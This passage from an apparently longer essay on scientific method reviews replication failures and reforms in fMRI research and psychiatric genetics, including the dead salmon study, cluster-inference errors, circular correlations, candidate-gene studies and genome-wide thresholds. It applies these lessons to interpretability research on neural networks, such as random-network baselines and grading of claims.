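An fMRI study runs a statistical test at each voxel, so some voxels will pass by chance. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated this by putting a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showing it 15 photographs of people in social situations and instructing it to judge the people's emotions. They tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001. About eight should have passed by chance, and 16 passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity. When the team applied either of two standard corrections for multiple tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold.

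The dead salmon experiment showed that fMRI analysis is unreliable without correction for multiple comparisons. The corrected analysis gave the right answer, though people often cite the experiment as proof that fMRI itself is unreliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) identifies the error correctly but attributes it to "standard analyses of the time", when most journal papers already used a correction. Bennett put the share that did not at 25 to 40 per cent.

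A correction can also be wrong. Many researchers use cluster tests, which look for groups of neighbouring active voxels that are too large to be due to chance. To set that size threshold, the software relies on an assumption about how far random activity spreads between neighbouring voxels. In 2016 Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson checked this with scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran about three million group analyses as if the people had been doing a task. Any effect was therefore false, and a valid test should have found an effect in 5 per cent of analyses. The three most popular software packages found effects in up to 70 per cent, depending on the settings.

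Real brain activity stays correlated over longer distances than the software assumed, so large clusters form by chance more often than it predicted. The problem was worst when researchers used a lenient threshold to decide which voxels could join a cluster. Tests on individual voxels did not have inflated error rates. The paper's most quoted sentence, which cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, was too broad, and its authors later corrected it.

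Eklund's team used real scans, with all their awkward properties, and removed only the effect that the analysis was supposed to find. This makes their study a better model for interpretability research than the dead salmon study.

### Correlations that were too high

In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues noticed that studies of emotion and personality often reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and a questionnaire score. Neither measurement is precise enough for that. If a personality scale has a reliability of 0.8 and an fMRI measure 0.7, the highest correlation one should expect, even when the underlying traits match perfectly, is

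√(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75.

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (2009) surveyed researchers about how they had calculated the correlations between brain activity and behavioral or personality scores in 55 papers. More than half had correlated every voxel with the score, picked the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the average correlation of those voxels, which guarantees a high number. With 16 participants, a voxel needs a correlation of about 0.74 to reach p < 0.001, so the reported average will be above 0.74 even if every voxel passed by luck.

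Vul's team first circulated the paper with "voodoo correlations" in its title, and some of the researchers it criticised replied before it appeared in print. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager argued that the analysis was not circular, because the whole-brain test established that a relationship existed and the correlation only described its size. They accepted that this size would be somewhat inflated. Their defence works when the whole-brain test corrects properly for the number of voxels, but readers and later researchers had often taken the sizes at face value. Circular analysis was also common outside social neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42 per cent.

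Small samples inflate effect sizes in a similar way. In 2022 Marek and colleagues used scans of nearly 50,000 people to look for links between brain measures and traits such as cognitive ability. The median correlation was 0.01, and only the strongest 1 per cent exceeded about 0.06. A typical study had around 25 participants, so few that a true correlation of zero can easily be measured as 0.4 or -0.4, and only the large estimates are likely to be published. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 four times out of five takes about 2,200 people, before any correction for multiple tests.

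Spisak, Bingel and Wager replied that these figures came mainly from testing brain measures one at a time. Models that combine many measures could give replicable results for some traits with 75 to 500 people. Gratton, Nelson and Gordon pointed out that researchers can collect much more data from each of a few people. Marek's results concern differences between people, so they do not undermine a finding like the face area, which is large enough to see in a single person.

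### From an active region to a mental process

Even if fear reliably activates the amygdala, an active amygdala does not establish that someone is afraid, because other mental states may activate it too. In 2006 Russell Poldrack called inferring a mental state from brain activity "reverse inference". To estimate how strong such evidence is, he used a database of published experiments to count how often language tasks and other tasks had activated Broca's area, a region long associated with language.

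| | Language tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's area active | 166 | 199 |
| Broca's area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

Language tasks activated the area 19.1 per cent of the time and other tasks 8.5 per cent. If someone starts out thinking that a task is as likely to involve language as not, then after seeing the area active the probability is

0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69.

Activation in Broca's area is weak evidence that a task involves language, and it is weaker still when language was unlikely to begin with. Of the 365 comparisons in the table that activated Broca's area, only 45 per cent involved language.

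Poldrack's argument did not end the practice. In 2011, a *New York Times* opinion article claimed that people literally love their iPhones. Its evidence was that the sound of one activated a brain region called the insula. Poldrack and dozens of colleagues wrote to the newspaper that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies. The same objection applies to features that researchers have named after the texts that activate them. Even if a feature labelled "deception" is active in most deceptive answers, we may learn little from its activity in a new answer unless someone has counted how often honest answers activate it too.

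### One dataset and seventy teams

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams the same scans of 108 people making gambling decisions, along with nine hypotheses about which regions would be active. Each team analysed the data in its usual way and answered yes or no to each hypothesis. No two teams used the same procedure. The share of teams answering yes was 84 per cent for one hypothesis, between 21 and 37 per cent for five, and about 6 per cent for the other three. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

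The organisers of the study, published in 2020, collected each team's full, unthresholded statistical map, and most of these maps were similar. Much of the disagreement arose when the teams converted a graded result into a yes or no. Many nevertheless took the study as further evidence that fMRI results depend on who does the analysis.

Published brain images usually colour the regions that pass a threshold and leave everything else blank, so a voxel just under the threshold looks the same as one with no response. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem. In one example, the usual image shows a single active region on the right side of the brain, but when weaker results fade out gradually instead, a matching response appears on the left. An earlier re-plotting of the 70 teams' results in this style showed more agreement than most readers had noticed.

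The teams' disagreement is a reason to worry about relying on any single team's yes-or-no answer, even though the teams appear to have seen similar brain activity. Circuits pose the same problem. A researcher has to choose a cut-off to decide which attention heads belong, so two circuits with different heads may come from nearly identical measurements.

### What changed, and how long it took

Correction for multiple tests improved fastest. Bennett estimated that the share of papers without a correction had fallen to about 10 per cent by 2012, three years after the salmon study. He is not a neutral judge of that study's influence, and reviewers were already pressing for corrections. Software developers also responded quickly to Eklund's findings. One of the three packages had contained a programming error for 15 years. Its developers fixed the error before Eklund's paper came out and soon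 added a more realistic model of how activity spreads.

Reporting took longer to improve. Poldrack and others published guidelines in 2008, but when Joshua Carp surveyed 241 fMRI papers in 2012, he found that many still omitted details needed to repeat the analysis, and that there were nearly as many analysis procedures as papers. In 2014 the Organization for Human Brain Mapping, a professional society, set up a Committee on Best Practice in Data Analysis and Sharing, known as COBIDAS. Its 2016 report listed what a paper should disclose, from the number of people excluded to the software version, and encouraged researchers to share their data and full statistical maps.

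Many researchers objected when an archive for sharing fMRI data opened in 2000 and one journal required its authors to contribute. More successful projects followed, including OpenfMRI for raw scans, NeuroVault for statistical maps, and a common file format introduced in 2016. Public funders also paid for very large studies whose data other scientists could use. Marek's analysis used three of these studies, and the 1,053 people in the face-area study came from one of them, the Human Connectome Project. These re-tests are good evidence that sharing has changed what researchers can check.

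Ordinary studies changed less. Szucs and Ioannidis compared more than a thousand of the most cited brain-imaging papers from 1990 to 2012 with papers in leading imaging journals from 2017 and 2018. The median sample in the highly cited fMRI experiments was 12 people. By 2018 the median in the leading journals was 24, twice as many but still close to the size that Marek found inadequate for linking brains to traits. About 45 per cent of the later papers reported how many participants they had excluded, up from 14 per cent, but only 9 of 273 had calculated in advance how many people they needed.

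Preregistration, in which researchers commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before seeing the results, became better established in 2013, when the journal *Cortex* began accepting papers based on their plans. The best evidence that this matters comes from psychology, where Scheel and colleagues found that 44 per cent of papers accepted this way supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas.

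Cost explains only part of this unevenness, since correcting a threshold is free but doubling a sample means paying for twice as many scans. The graded images that Taylor and colleagues recommend are also free and discard no information, yet few papers used them 13 years after other researchers proposed them in 2012. Taylor's group of 42 authors therefore worked with software developers to build the option into common tools, which may increase its use more than another recommendation would.

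### Neuroscience on a microchip

These reforms make fluke results less likely, but they do less to show whether a method leads to understanding when its results are real. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether neuroscience methods lead to understanding by applying them to a system that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers and games consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as its behaviours.

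In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed each transistor from a simulated chip in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so the reasoning used in brain lesion studies would label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors." An engineer would reject that label because a transistor does a small general job, such as contributing to addition, that one game's code may need when another's does not. The researchers also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, although these had no direct role in setting it. Other standard analyses detected real structure, including the chip's clock signal, but none came close to explaining how the processor works.

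One fair objection to the comparison is that engineers designed the chip to run any program with the same general-purpose parts, whereas brains and trained networks may develop specialised ones, as the stimulation of the face area suggests. Another is that whole games are a poor choice of behaviour. A patient neuroscientist would have tried simpler tasks and removed groups of transistors.

But the study undermines one common reason for optimism about interpretability, which is that its researchers have much better experimental access than neuroscientists do. Jonas and Kording had nearly all of the same advantages. They could record every transistor at every moment, remove any of them precisely, and repeat the experiment as often as they liked, and the methods still produced misleading descriptions. The invented attention head in the first section, whose removal also damaged answers about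 capital cities, closely resembles the Donkey Kong transistor.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Méloux and colleagues argue that networks with random weights are interpretability's dead salmon. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of such networks from circuit searches and from methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm, as well as from the sparse autoencoders and probes mentioned earlier. In an early example, heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture mattered to an image classifier still looked convincing after the classifier's weights had been randomised.

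The remedy they propose is a null baseline: apply the same method to many random versions of the network and see how often they do as well as the trained one. With B random versions,

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Twenty versions are enough to reach p = 1/21, or just under 0.05.

They tried this on three probing tasks, using 100 random versions of the network for each. In the first, a probe used each layer of BERT to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. All the trained layers beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers came closer. In the second task, identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

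The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Earlier researchers had treated success at this as a sign that language models build a model of the world. This time the random versions kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. From the embeddings alone, a probe could explain about 45 per cent of the variation in location. By the last random layer, this had fallen to about 38 per cent, and the trained layers did clearly better. The finding therefore held up, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

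A random network differs from the dead salmon because its activations still depend on the words it receives. A probe that fails the test has therefore found nothing that training added, but the trained network may still contain the information. Méloux and colleagues make this point about parts of speech. They also describe baselines for other questions, such as randomising a single layer or using a partly trained copy of the network.

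They think the salmon analogy understates the problem in another way. A routine correction removed Bennett's error, but comparison with a baseline can't distinguish between explanations that fit a trained network equally well. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the network's output perfectly, and comparison with any number of random networks wouldn't distinguish either circuit from the full account.

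### What networks make easier

An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the account that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the other account. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability is better placed than other sciences partly because researchers can intervene so freely, but they add that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate accounts.

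Neuroscientists can seldom do anything comparable. Feinstein's team had only three patients with a rare disease, and Parvizi's could stimulate only where doctors had placed electrodes. No one can give a person the same experience twice with a single brain cell changed. Interpretability researchers can repeat a run exactly, undo an ablation, and send the whole network to a critic. Several of the baselines that Méloux and colleagues recommend need at most one extra run of the network. Costs kept fMRI samples small for twenty years, but interpretability researchers have little such excuse for omitting these checks.

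These advantages have limits. Outsiders can't examine the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet or other closed models, so only the developer can repeat some of the best-known experiments in full. When experiments are easy to repeat, it is also easy to try hundreds of settings and report the most attractive result. A neuroscientist with 20 costly scans can do this only when analyzing the data.

The face area lies in roughly the same place in most people, so Kanwisher could look for it in a new volunteer and other researchers could outline it in more than a thousand. Two networks trained from different random starting points have no such shared anatomy. The head that copies names in one training run of GPT-2 small may have a counterpart in another, but knowing the first head's layer and number does little to help a researcher find the second.

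## How did genetics respond when its gene findings failed to replicate?

Human genes, unlike the components of neural networks, lie in the same place in nearly everyone, so when one group links a stretch of chromosome 11 to an illness, another group can examine the same stretch in other patients. From the late 1980s, psychiatric geneticists announced many gene findings, most of which failed to replicate. The field responded by setting a much higher standard for claiming a new gene. Medical geneticists later began to grade old claims publicly and sometimes downgraded them. These reforms changed new research a great deal, but for years they did little to stop people from building on claims that had already failed.

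### The Amish family

In February 1987 Janice Egeland and colleagues reported that a gene on chromosome 11 predisposed members of an Old Order Amish family to bipolar disorder. They used linkage analysis, a search for a stretch of DNA that the ill members of a family have inherited in common. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mental Illness Theory--Study Raises Doubts* (1989), 19 of the family's 81 members had the illness, and all 19 shared the same stretch. The Amish suited this research because they have large families and clear paternity, and they prohibit the alcohol and drugs that can confuse a diagnosis.

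Geneticists measure linkage with a LOD score:

LOD = log₁₀ [P(family data, if the gene is near the marker) / P(family data, if it is elsewhere)].

A score of 3, the usual threshold at the time, means the data are 1,000 times as likely if the gene is near the marker as if it is not. Egeland's team reported a score above 4.

Two years later, Kelsoe, Ginns and colleagues re-examined the family in *Re-evaluation of the linkage relationship between chromosome 11p loci and the gene* (1989). Two relatives who had been healthy in the first study had become ill, and neither had the shared stretch of DNA. With these two diagnoses and several new family members included, the evidence for linkage fell below the threshold. The team also examined 31 more distant relatives, eight of whom had bipolar disorder or a related illness, and found no linkage.

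A simplified family shows how two people could do so much damage. Suppose that ten ill children all inherit the marker from an ill parent. Each had a one-in-two chance of inheriting it anyway, so the score is log₁₀(2¹⁰), or 3.01. Now add two ill children who did not inherit it. A nearby gene could still explain them, because chromosomes swap segments between generations and a gene can become separated from its marker. But this would have to have happened in two cases out of twelve, and the best score is now

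LOD = log₁₀ [(5/6)¹⁰ × (1/6)² / (1/2)¹²] ≈ 1.26.

The odds have dropped from about 1,000 to 1 to about 18 to 1. Even a LOD score that looks overwhelming can depend on a few diagnoses.

Egeland and several of her 1987 colleagues co-wrote the re-evaluation. *Nature* had published the original paper and also published the re-evaluation, in an issue that carried a news item by Robertson (1989), *False start on manic depression*. Readers who had learned of the finding from the journal therefore had a good chance of learning that it had weakened.

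Another group then reanalysed the DNA of the 81 family members, using four definitions of who counted as ill, and found no significant linkage. *Absence of linkage between chromosome 11p15 markers and manic-depressive illness* also reports no linkage in a Belgian family, tested with the same markers, diagnostic criteria and genetic assumptions as the Amish study.

Kelsoe told the Los Angeles Times that the original result might have been a statistical fluke, or that different genes might cause the illness in different branches of the family. The second explanation was reasonable, since many genes contribute to bipolar disorder. But anyone could use it to explain away a failure to replicate the result in any other family, so the most damaging evidence against the 1987 claim came from the original family.

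In 1988 Hugh Gurling and colleagues made a similar claim about schizophrenia, linking it to chromosome 5 in seven British and Icelandic families. Five other laboratories could not find the link in the families they studied. Nobody else could check the result in Gurling's families, because he had not been able to share their DNA.

### Suggestive, significant and confirmed

Once researchers could search the whole genome for linkage, a threshold of 3 became too lenient, because each search was more likely to produce a high score by chance. Eric Lander and Leonid Kruglyak proposed a new scale in *Genetic dissection of complex traits* (1995). To prevent many false claims without suppressing true hints, they defined each grade by how often such a result would occur by chance alone in a search of the whole genome.

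| Grade | Standard | LOD score, traditional family analysis | LOD score, comparing DNA shared by ill siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestive | Chance produces about one such result per search | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Significant | Chance produces one in about 20 searches | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Confirmed | A significant result, then support at P < 0.01 in a new sample | – | – |

No score, however high, could make a finding "confirmed" without new data. Researchers could still publish a weak result, provided they called it suggestive.

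Geneticists still use these thresholds. The recent study *Identification of Nuclear Genetic Loci Linked to Clinical Features of the m.3243A>G Mitochondrial DNA Variant* calls the scores of 1.86 and 3.3 "widely accepted". *Y Chromosome Lineage- and Village-Specific Genes on Chromosomes 1p22 and 6q27 Control Visceral Leishmaniasis in Sudan*, which used the higher pair, shows why the lower grade needs a cautious name. When its researchers mapped their first results more finely, the evidence on chromosome 5 weakened and the evidence on chromosome 13 disappeared.

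Better grading could not make linkage analysis work for illnesses that many genes influence slightly. In 1983 the method had located the gene for Huntington's disease, which has a single genetic cause. But by the late 1990s, searches for psychiatric genes had produced few highly significant results and even fewer that other groups could replicate. Diabetes and asthma researchers were having similar trouble, so unreliable psychiatric diagnoses can't have been the whole explanation.

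### Six out of 166

Researchers had meanwhile taken up a cheaper method. They picked a gene whose biology seemed relevant to a disease (a candidate gene) and compared how often patients and healthy people carried a particular variant of it.

*A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002), by Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues, covered more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Of the 166 that had been studied at least three times, six had replicated consistently.

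Well over half of the other 160 associations had been replicated at least once, so a single successful replication may mean little. If ten groups test an association that doesn't exist, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will get a positive result. Journals' preference for positive results makes this worse, because readers may never hear about the failures.

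Some of the inconsistent associations were real, however. In 2003 Kirk Lohmueller, Hirschhorn and colleagues combined 301 studies of 25 reported associations. When they pooled the follow-up studies, eight associations held up, though their effects were modest. A later review, *Genome-wide association studies for common diseases and complex traits*, concluded from this that some reported associations were correct, but far fewer than half. Many follow-up studies had been too small to tell a modest effect from none.

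### Why most early findings were false

A threshold of P < 0.05 means that 5 per cent of tests on variants with no effect will come out positive. It doesn't mean that 5 per cent of positive results are false. That share also depends on how many of the tested variants matter and on the power of the studies, which is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists:

share of positive results that are true = (prior × power) / [prior × power + (1 − prior) × threshold],

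where the prior is the proportion of tested variants that really affect the disease. With 10,000 tests and a power of 50 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Prior | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 450 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 500 | 1% |

Candidate-gene researchers had biological reasons for choosing their genes, so they could believe that their studies belonged in the top row. But the brain uses thousands of genes, and researchers could have given plausible reasons for choosing many of them.

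A power of 50 per cent was also optimistic. The variant with the strongest signal in a large 2018 study of depression raised the odds of the illness by 4.4 per cent, and a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 0.05 threshold. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller found a median sample of 345 in studies from 2000 to 2009 that tested candidate genes together with a person's environment. For effects that small, a study of that size is hardly more likely to give a positive result when the effect exists than when it doesn't, so a positive result is almost no evidence of an effect.

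Replication quickly raises the share of positive findings that are true. In the middle row, a second independent study of each positive result would leave 25 true findings and about 25 false ones. A third study would raise the true share from about half to 91 per cent. This works only if researchers also publish failed replications and test exactly the same association each time.

### Stress and the serotonin transporter

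The most famous candidate gene makes the serotonin transporter, the protein on which many antidepressants act. A stretch of DNA next to the gene comes in a short and a long form, and the gene is less active in people with the short one. Early studies disagreed about whether the short form made depression more likely. In *Influence of life stress on depression* (2003), Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed that the short form matters only in people who go through stressful events, which would explain the disagreement.

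The study used data on 847 New Zealanders whom a long-running project had followed since early childhood. The researchers counted stressful events, such as job loss or a breakup, between ages 21 and 26, and assessed depression at 26. Among people with four or more such events, 33 per cent of those with at least one short copy had been depressed in the past year, compared with 17 per cent of those with two long copies.

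That contrast comes from 91 people with a short copy, about 30 of whom had depression, and 29 people without one, five of whom did. Three more cases in the smaller group would have raised its rate from 17 to 28 per cent. The test of the interaction between gene and stress used the whole sample and gave P = 0.02 for self-reported symptoms and P = 0.056 for diagnosed depression.

Caspi and colleagues made several sensible checks. Reports from people who knew the participants well fitted the same pattern, as did data on childhood maltreatment. The interaction did not "predict" depression at 18 or 21, before the stressful events had happened. But all these checks drew on the same group of people, so they were less able than a new sample to rule out a chance pattern. Caspi and colleagues called speculation about clinical uses premature until others had replicated the findings. By July 2018 the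 paper had more than 8,000 citations.

### Meta-analyses that disagreed

In 2009 Neil Risch and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 14,250 participants. Stressful events clearly raised the risk of depression, but the gene made no difference, alone or in combination with stress. Two years later Katja Karg and colleagues pooled 54 studies and found strong support for an interaction between the gene and stress. Their analysis included a wider range of stresses, such as childhood maltreatment and serious medical illness. When they limited it to the studies in Risch's review, the support disappeared.

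Caspi and other defenders argued in 2010 that the larger studies had measured stress badly. Large studies tended to use short questionnaires because interviews take time, and the studies with careful interviews had mostly found the effect. This was a serious objection, because poor measurement makes an interaction harder to detect.

Selective publication could produce the same pattern, though, because careful studies tend to be small, and a small study with a negative result is easy to leave unpublished. Duncan and Keller found signs of this across the wider literature on gene-environment interactions. 96 per cent of first reports of an interaction were positive, compared with 27 per cent of replication attempts, and the negative replications had larger samples than the positive ones.

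Robert Culverhouse and a large group of collaborators later committed to an analysis plan in advance and applied it to data on 38,802 people. They found no support for the 2003 claim.

### Eighteen genes at once

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues extended this test to the 18 genes most often studied for depression, using several large datasets covering 621,214 people. They registered their main analysis plan beforehand. For 16 of the genes, most of the research had focused on one variant. The team tested each of these variants against up to eight measures of depression. They also tested each variant with 16 combinations of depression measure and type of adversity, each analysed in two ways.

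The team set a lenient significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which corrected for the number of variants but not for the number of outcomes. None of the interactions passed. One variant passed on its own, with an effect so small that a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect it reliably. The team had run about 120 tests of single variants, so chance alone would produce about 120 × 0.003, or roughly 0.4, positive results, and one is unremarkable. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

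Border's team used a simulation to answer the measurement objection. They took an effect that a study of 1,000 people would have a 50% chance of detecting, then supposed that coin tosses had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma. With their larger sample, they would still have detected the effect almost every time. Their measures were also good enough to detect a known cause of depression, childhood trauma, which raised the odds by a factor of 1.66. The estimated interaction between trauma and the serotonin transporter variant was a factor of 0.99, where 1 means no interaction.

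As a further check, they ran the same test on the 16 strongest signals from a separate search of the whole genome. Three passed, about as many as one would expect for such small effects. This shows that the procedure could find real associations, so the candidate genes' failure is evidence against them. The equivalent check in interpretability is to test a method on a network whose mechanism is already known.

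The study covered mainly people of European ancestry, many of whom were recalling events from decades earlier, and it can't rule out tiny effects or effects limited to unusual circumstances. But its evidence is strong enough to reject the large effects that the candidate-gene literature had reported in ordinary samples.

### A threshold for the whole genome

By the time Border's paper appeared, much of genetics had abandoned candidate genes for genome-wide association studies. These studies compare patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands or millions of variants, instead of testing a few genes chosen beforehand. At the old significance threshold of p < 0.05, a million tests would produce about 50,000 false positives.

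The human genome has more than a million common variants, but people inherit neighbouring variants together, so many tests repeat one another. In people of European ancestry the common variants amount to roughly a million independent tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive in the whole search at about 5 per cent, researchers divide the usual threshold by that number:

0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005, or 5 in 100 million.

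The formula used earlier implies that about 99.5 per cent of the results that pass will be true, even if only one variant in 10,000 matters and a study has only 10 per cent power. The figure of one million is an estimate, and it is too low for populations of African ancestry, whose genomes are more varied.

Passing such a threshold takes very large samples, so groups that had competed began to pool their data. In 2007, the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium compared about 2,000 patients for each of seven diseases against the same 3,000 healthy people. The Psychiatric Genomics Consortium searched for depression variants in 2013 with 9,240 patients, and none passed. Its 2018 study included 135,458 patients and found 44 regions of the genome associated with depression.

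### What counted as a replication

A significance threshold protects against chance findings, but not against a badly chosen comparison group or a laboratory error. *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (June 2007), by a working group from the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute, lists criteria for a successful replication. The new study should be large enough to distinguish the claimed effect from no effect, and preferably use independent data. It should examine the same or a very similar trait in a similar population. It should also find an effect of similar size, in the same direction, for the same variant or one that people almost always inherit with it.

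The requirement about the variant came from experience with DTNBP1, a gene that researchers had linked to schizophrenia in Irish families. Others reported confirming the link elsewhere, but the various studies had implicated different versions of the gene, so it wasn't clear that any of them had replicated another. Two interpretability papers could likewise agree that an attention head matters for a task but disagree about what it does.

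*Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* also sets conditions for counting a replication as failed. The study must have enough power to detect the original effect and must use a population with a similar genetic structure. A failure in a genetically different population doesn't necessarily refute the claim, because a marker that tracks a nearby causal variant well in one population may track it poorly in another. But researchers who offer this explanation must show the difference with data.

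The group called replication within the first paper desirable but did not require it. A preliminary finding could still be useful if researchers described it as preliminary and released the full results. A second sample soon became a normal part of a genome-wide study, partly because consortia made one easier to obtain. First estimates of an effect also tend to be too high, as they were in brain imaging, and a second sample gives a less biased estimate.

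The group also asked the journal that had published the original claim to invite and publish follow-up studies, perhaps within three to nine months. It cited the *American Journal of Human Genetics*, which had published a set of failed replications of a genome-wide study of Parkinson's disease. A new government archive, dbGaP, would let other researchers apply for the individual-level data behind a result.

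In 2012 the journal *Behavior Genetics* announced a stricter policy for candidate-gene papers. Its editor, John Hewitt, wrote that many findings of the previous decade were probably wrong or misleading. The journal would expect papers to have adequate statistical power, correct for every source of multiple testing, and directly replicate new findings.

### The claims that outlived the reforms

One journal's policy can't stop researchers from publishing elsewhere. Border's team counted papers on depression candidate genes from 1991 to 2016 and found no decline in interest, although the genome-wide threshold, the replication criteria and several negative meta-analyses had all appeared by then. The people running large genome-wide studies had mostly stopped believing in the old genes, but many other researchers kept studying them and could cite many positive papers in support.

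Attitudes have shifted further since 2019. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders and metabolic phenotypes* is itself a candidate-gene study, but it cites Border's results and describes its own as further support for moving away from such studies. *New Evidence for the Role of the Blood-Brain Barrier and Inflammation in Stress-Associated Depression* kept the idea that genes and stress interact, but tested it on 19,296 genes in 109,360 people instead of choosing a favoured gene in advance. That seems a reasonable way to preserve the plausible part of the 2003 hypothesis.

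Smaller studies are still being published. *A genetic study of immunity in depression and interactions with childhood maltreatment*, published in 2026, looked for genes whose association with depression depended on maltreatment. It used data from 749 people, 99 of whom had depression, and tried to confirm the results in another 509. Almost nothing in the second group survived correction for multiple tests, so the researchers checked the original findings there at P < 0.05. Across the five kinds of maltreatment, 75 of 717 findings (10.5 per cent) passed, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Some of that excess may reflect real effects, but the tests overlap, and most of the findings failed.

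### When the gene is already on a test panel

Weak claims about rare inherited diseases can do more direct harm, because laboratories include the genes in tests for patients. As sequencing became cheaper, laboratories added more genes to these tests, sometimes because a few patients had a rare variant that was missing from a few hundred healthy people. Later databases of tens of thousands of people showed that rare variants are collectively common. If each of 20 genes has a rare variant in 2 per cent of healthy people, about a third of healthy people will have at least one.

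The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), funded by the US National Institutes of Health, grades claims that a particular gene causes a particular disease. Its curators give each claim up to 12 points for genetic evidence, such as variants in unrelated patients, and up to 6 for experimental evidence, such as the effect of a variant in cells or mice.

| Class | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Definitive | 12 to 18 points, and the claim has held up over time in several publications |
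| Strong | 12 to 18 points, without that record |
| Moderate | 7 to 11 points |
| Limited | Up to 6 points |
| No known disease relationship | Nobody has reported evidence that the gene causes the disease |
| Disputed | The original evidence no longer looks convincing, or conflicting evidence has appeared |
| Refuted | The evidence against the claim clearly outweighs the evidence for it |

Curators can't rate a gene above "limited" on laboratory experiments alone. Even if disabling a gene gives a mouse an abnormal heartbeat, researchers still need to show that variants in that gene make people ill. Curators can also label a weakened claim "disputed" or "refuted". Without those labels, a gene whose link to disease had been abandoned would look the same as one that nobody had studied.

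In 2018 a ClinGen group led by Michael Gollob re-examined 21 genes that laboratories were testing for Brugada syndrome, a heart rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. Three teams of curators independently scored the evidence for each gene. They rated SCN5A as definitive and the other 20 as limited. A panel of clinical experts then reviewed the evidence and downgraded all 20 to disputed. They judged that the existing evidence did not support the claims linking these genes to the syndrome, whereas "limited" would have suggested that better evidence may yet arrive.

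The evidence was somewhat stronger for long QT syndrome, another dangerous rhythm disorder, when its genes were reassessed in 2020. Of 17 genes, three had definitive evidence for the typical form of the disease. Four more had strong or definitive evidence for forms with unusual features, and one had moderate evidence. The evidence for the other nine was limited or disputed.

ClinGen's grades matter because a doctor who finds a rare variant in a disputed gene may conclude that it explains a patient's illness. The doctor may then test the patient's relatives and reassure those without the variant, even though the result can't show whether they are at risk. ClinGen can't make a laboratory stop testing a gene, but it publishes its grades in one place where doctors and laboratories can check them.

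Each grade applies to a precise claim about a gene and a disease. SCN10A is among the 20 disputed genes for Brugada syndrome, where the disputed claim is that a rare variant in the gene can cause the disease by itself. A 2013 genome-wide study found that common variants in the same region affect the risk. A status register for interpretability would need the same precision. The claim that middle-layer MLPs contribute to recalling facts could keep a high grade even if the claim that one layer stores a given fact was downgraded.

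### What does not carry over to networks

The genome-wide threshold works because geneticists roughly agree on how many places there are to look. Interpretability researchers sometimes know this number too. For example, a search over the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small could divide 0.05 by 144 and use a threshold of about 0.0003. But a researcher may also look at neurons, connections or SAE features, and a layer's activations contain an unlimited number of directions. Someone who finds a good direction by training, as Makelov's team did, has tried an enormous but unknown number of candidates, so they can't calculate a threshold this way.

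Geneticists also have a common scale for results. An odds ratio of 1.04 per copy of a variant means much the same in two studies of the same disease, so researchers can pool the results and check whether a replication found an effect of similar size. Circuit studies instead report logit differences, probabilities or percentages recovered. A single circuit's score also depends heavily on the ablation method, so two studies can report different scores for the same circuit and both be correct.

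Interpretability researchers face a further obstacle because they have no single population to sample. Genetic studies sample people from a population that researchers can describe, and a larger sample gives a better estimate for that population. An interpretability result might apply to more sentences of one template, to other ways of posing the task, to the same architecture trained again, or to different models. Researchers can learn a lot about how one copy of GPT-2 handles ten thousand prompts, but they have still sampled only one model.

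A strict significance threshold also gives little protection in interpretability, because researchers can easily generate more prompts until almost any difference passes, however small and unimportant. Geneticists have to recruit many thousands of people to reach their threshold of 5 in 100 million. Their mistakes came largely from samples that were too small, and larger samples exposed them. More data would not settle a dispute like the one between Makelov's and Wu's groups, which was mostly about how to interpret the results.

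## How strongly may a mechanistic claim be worded?

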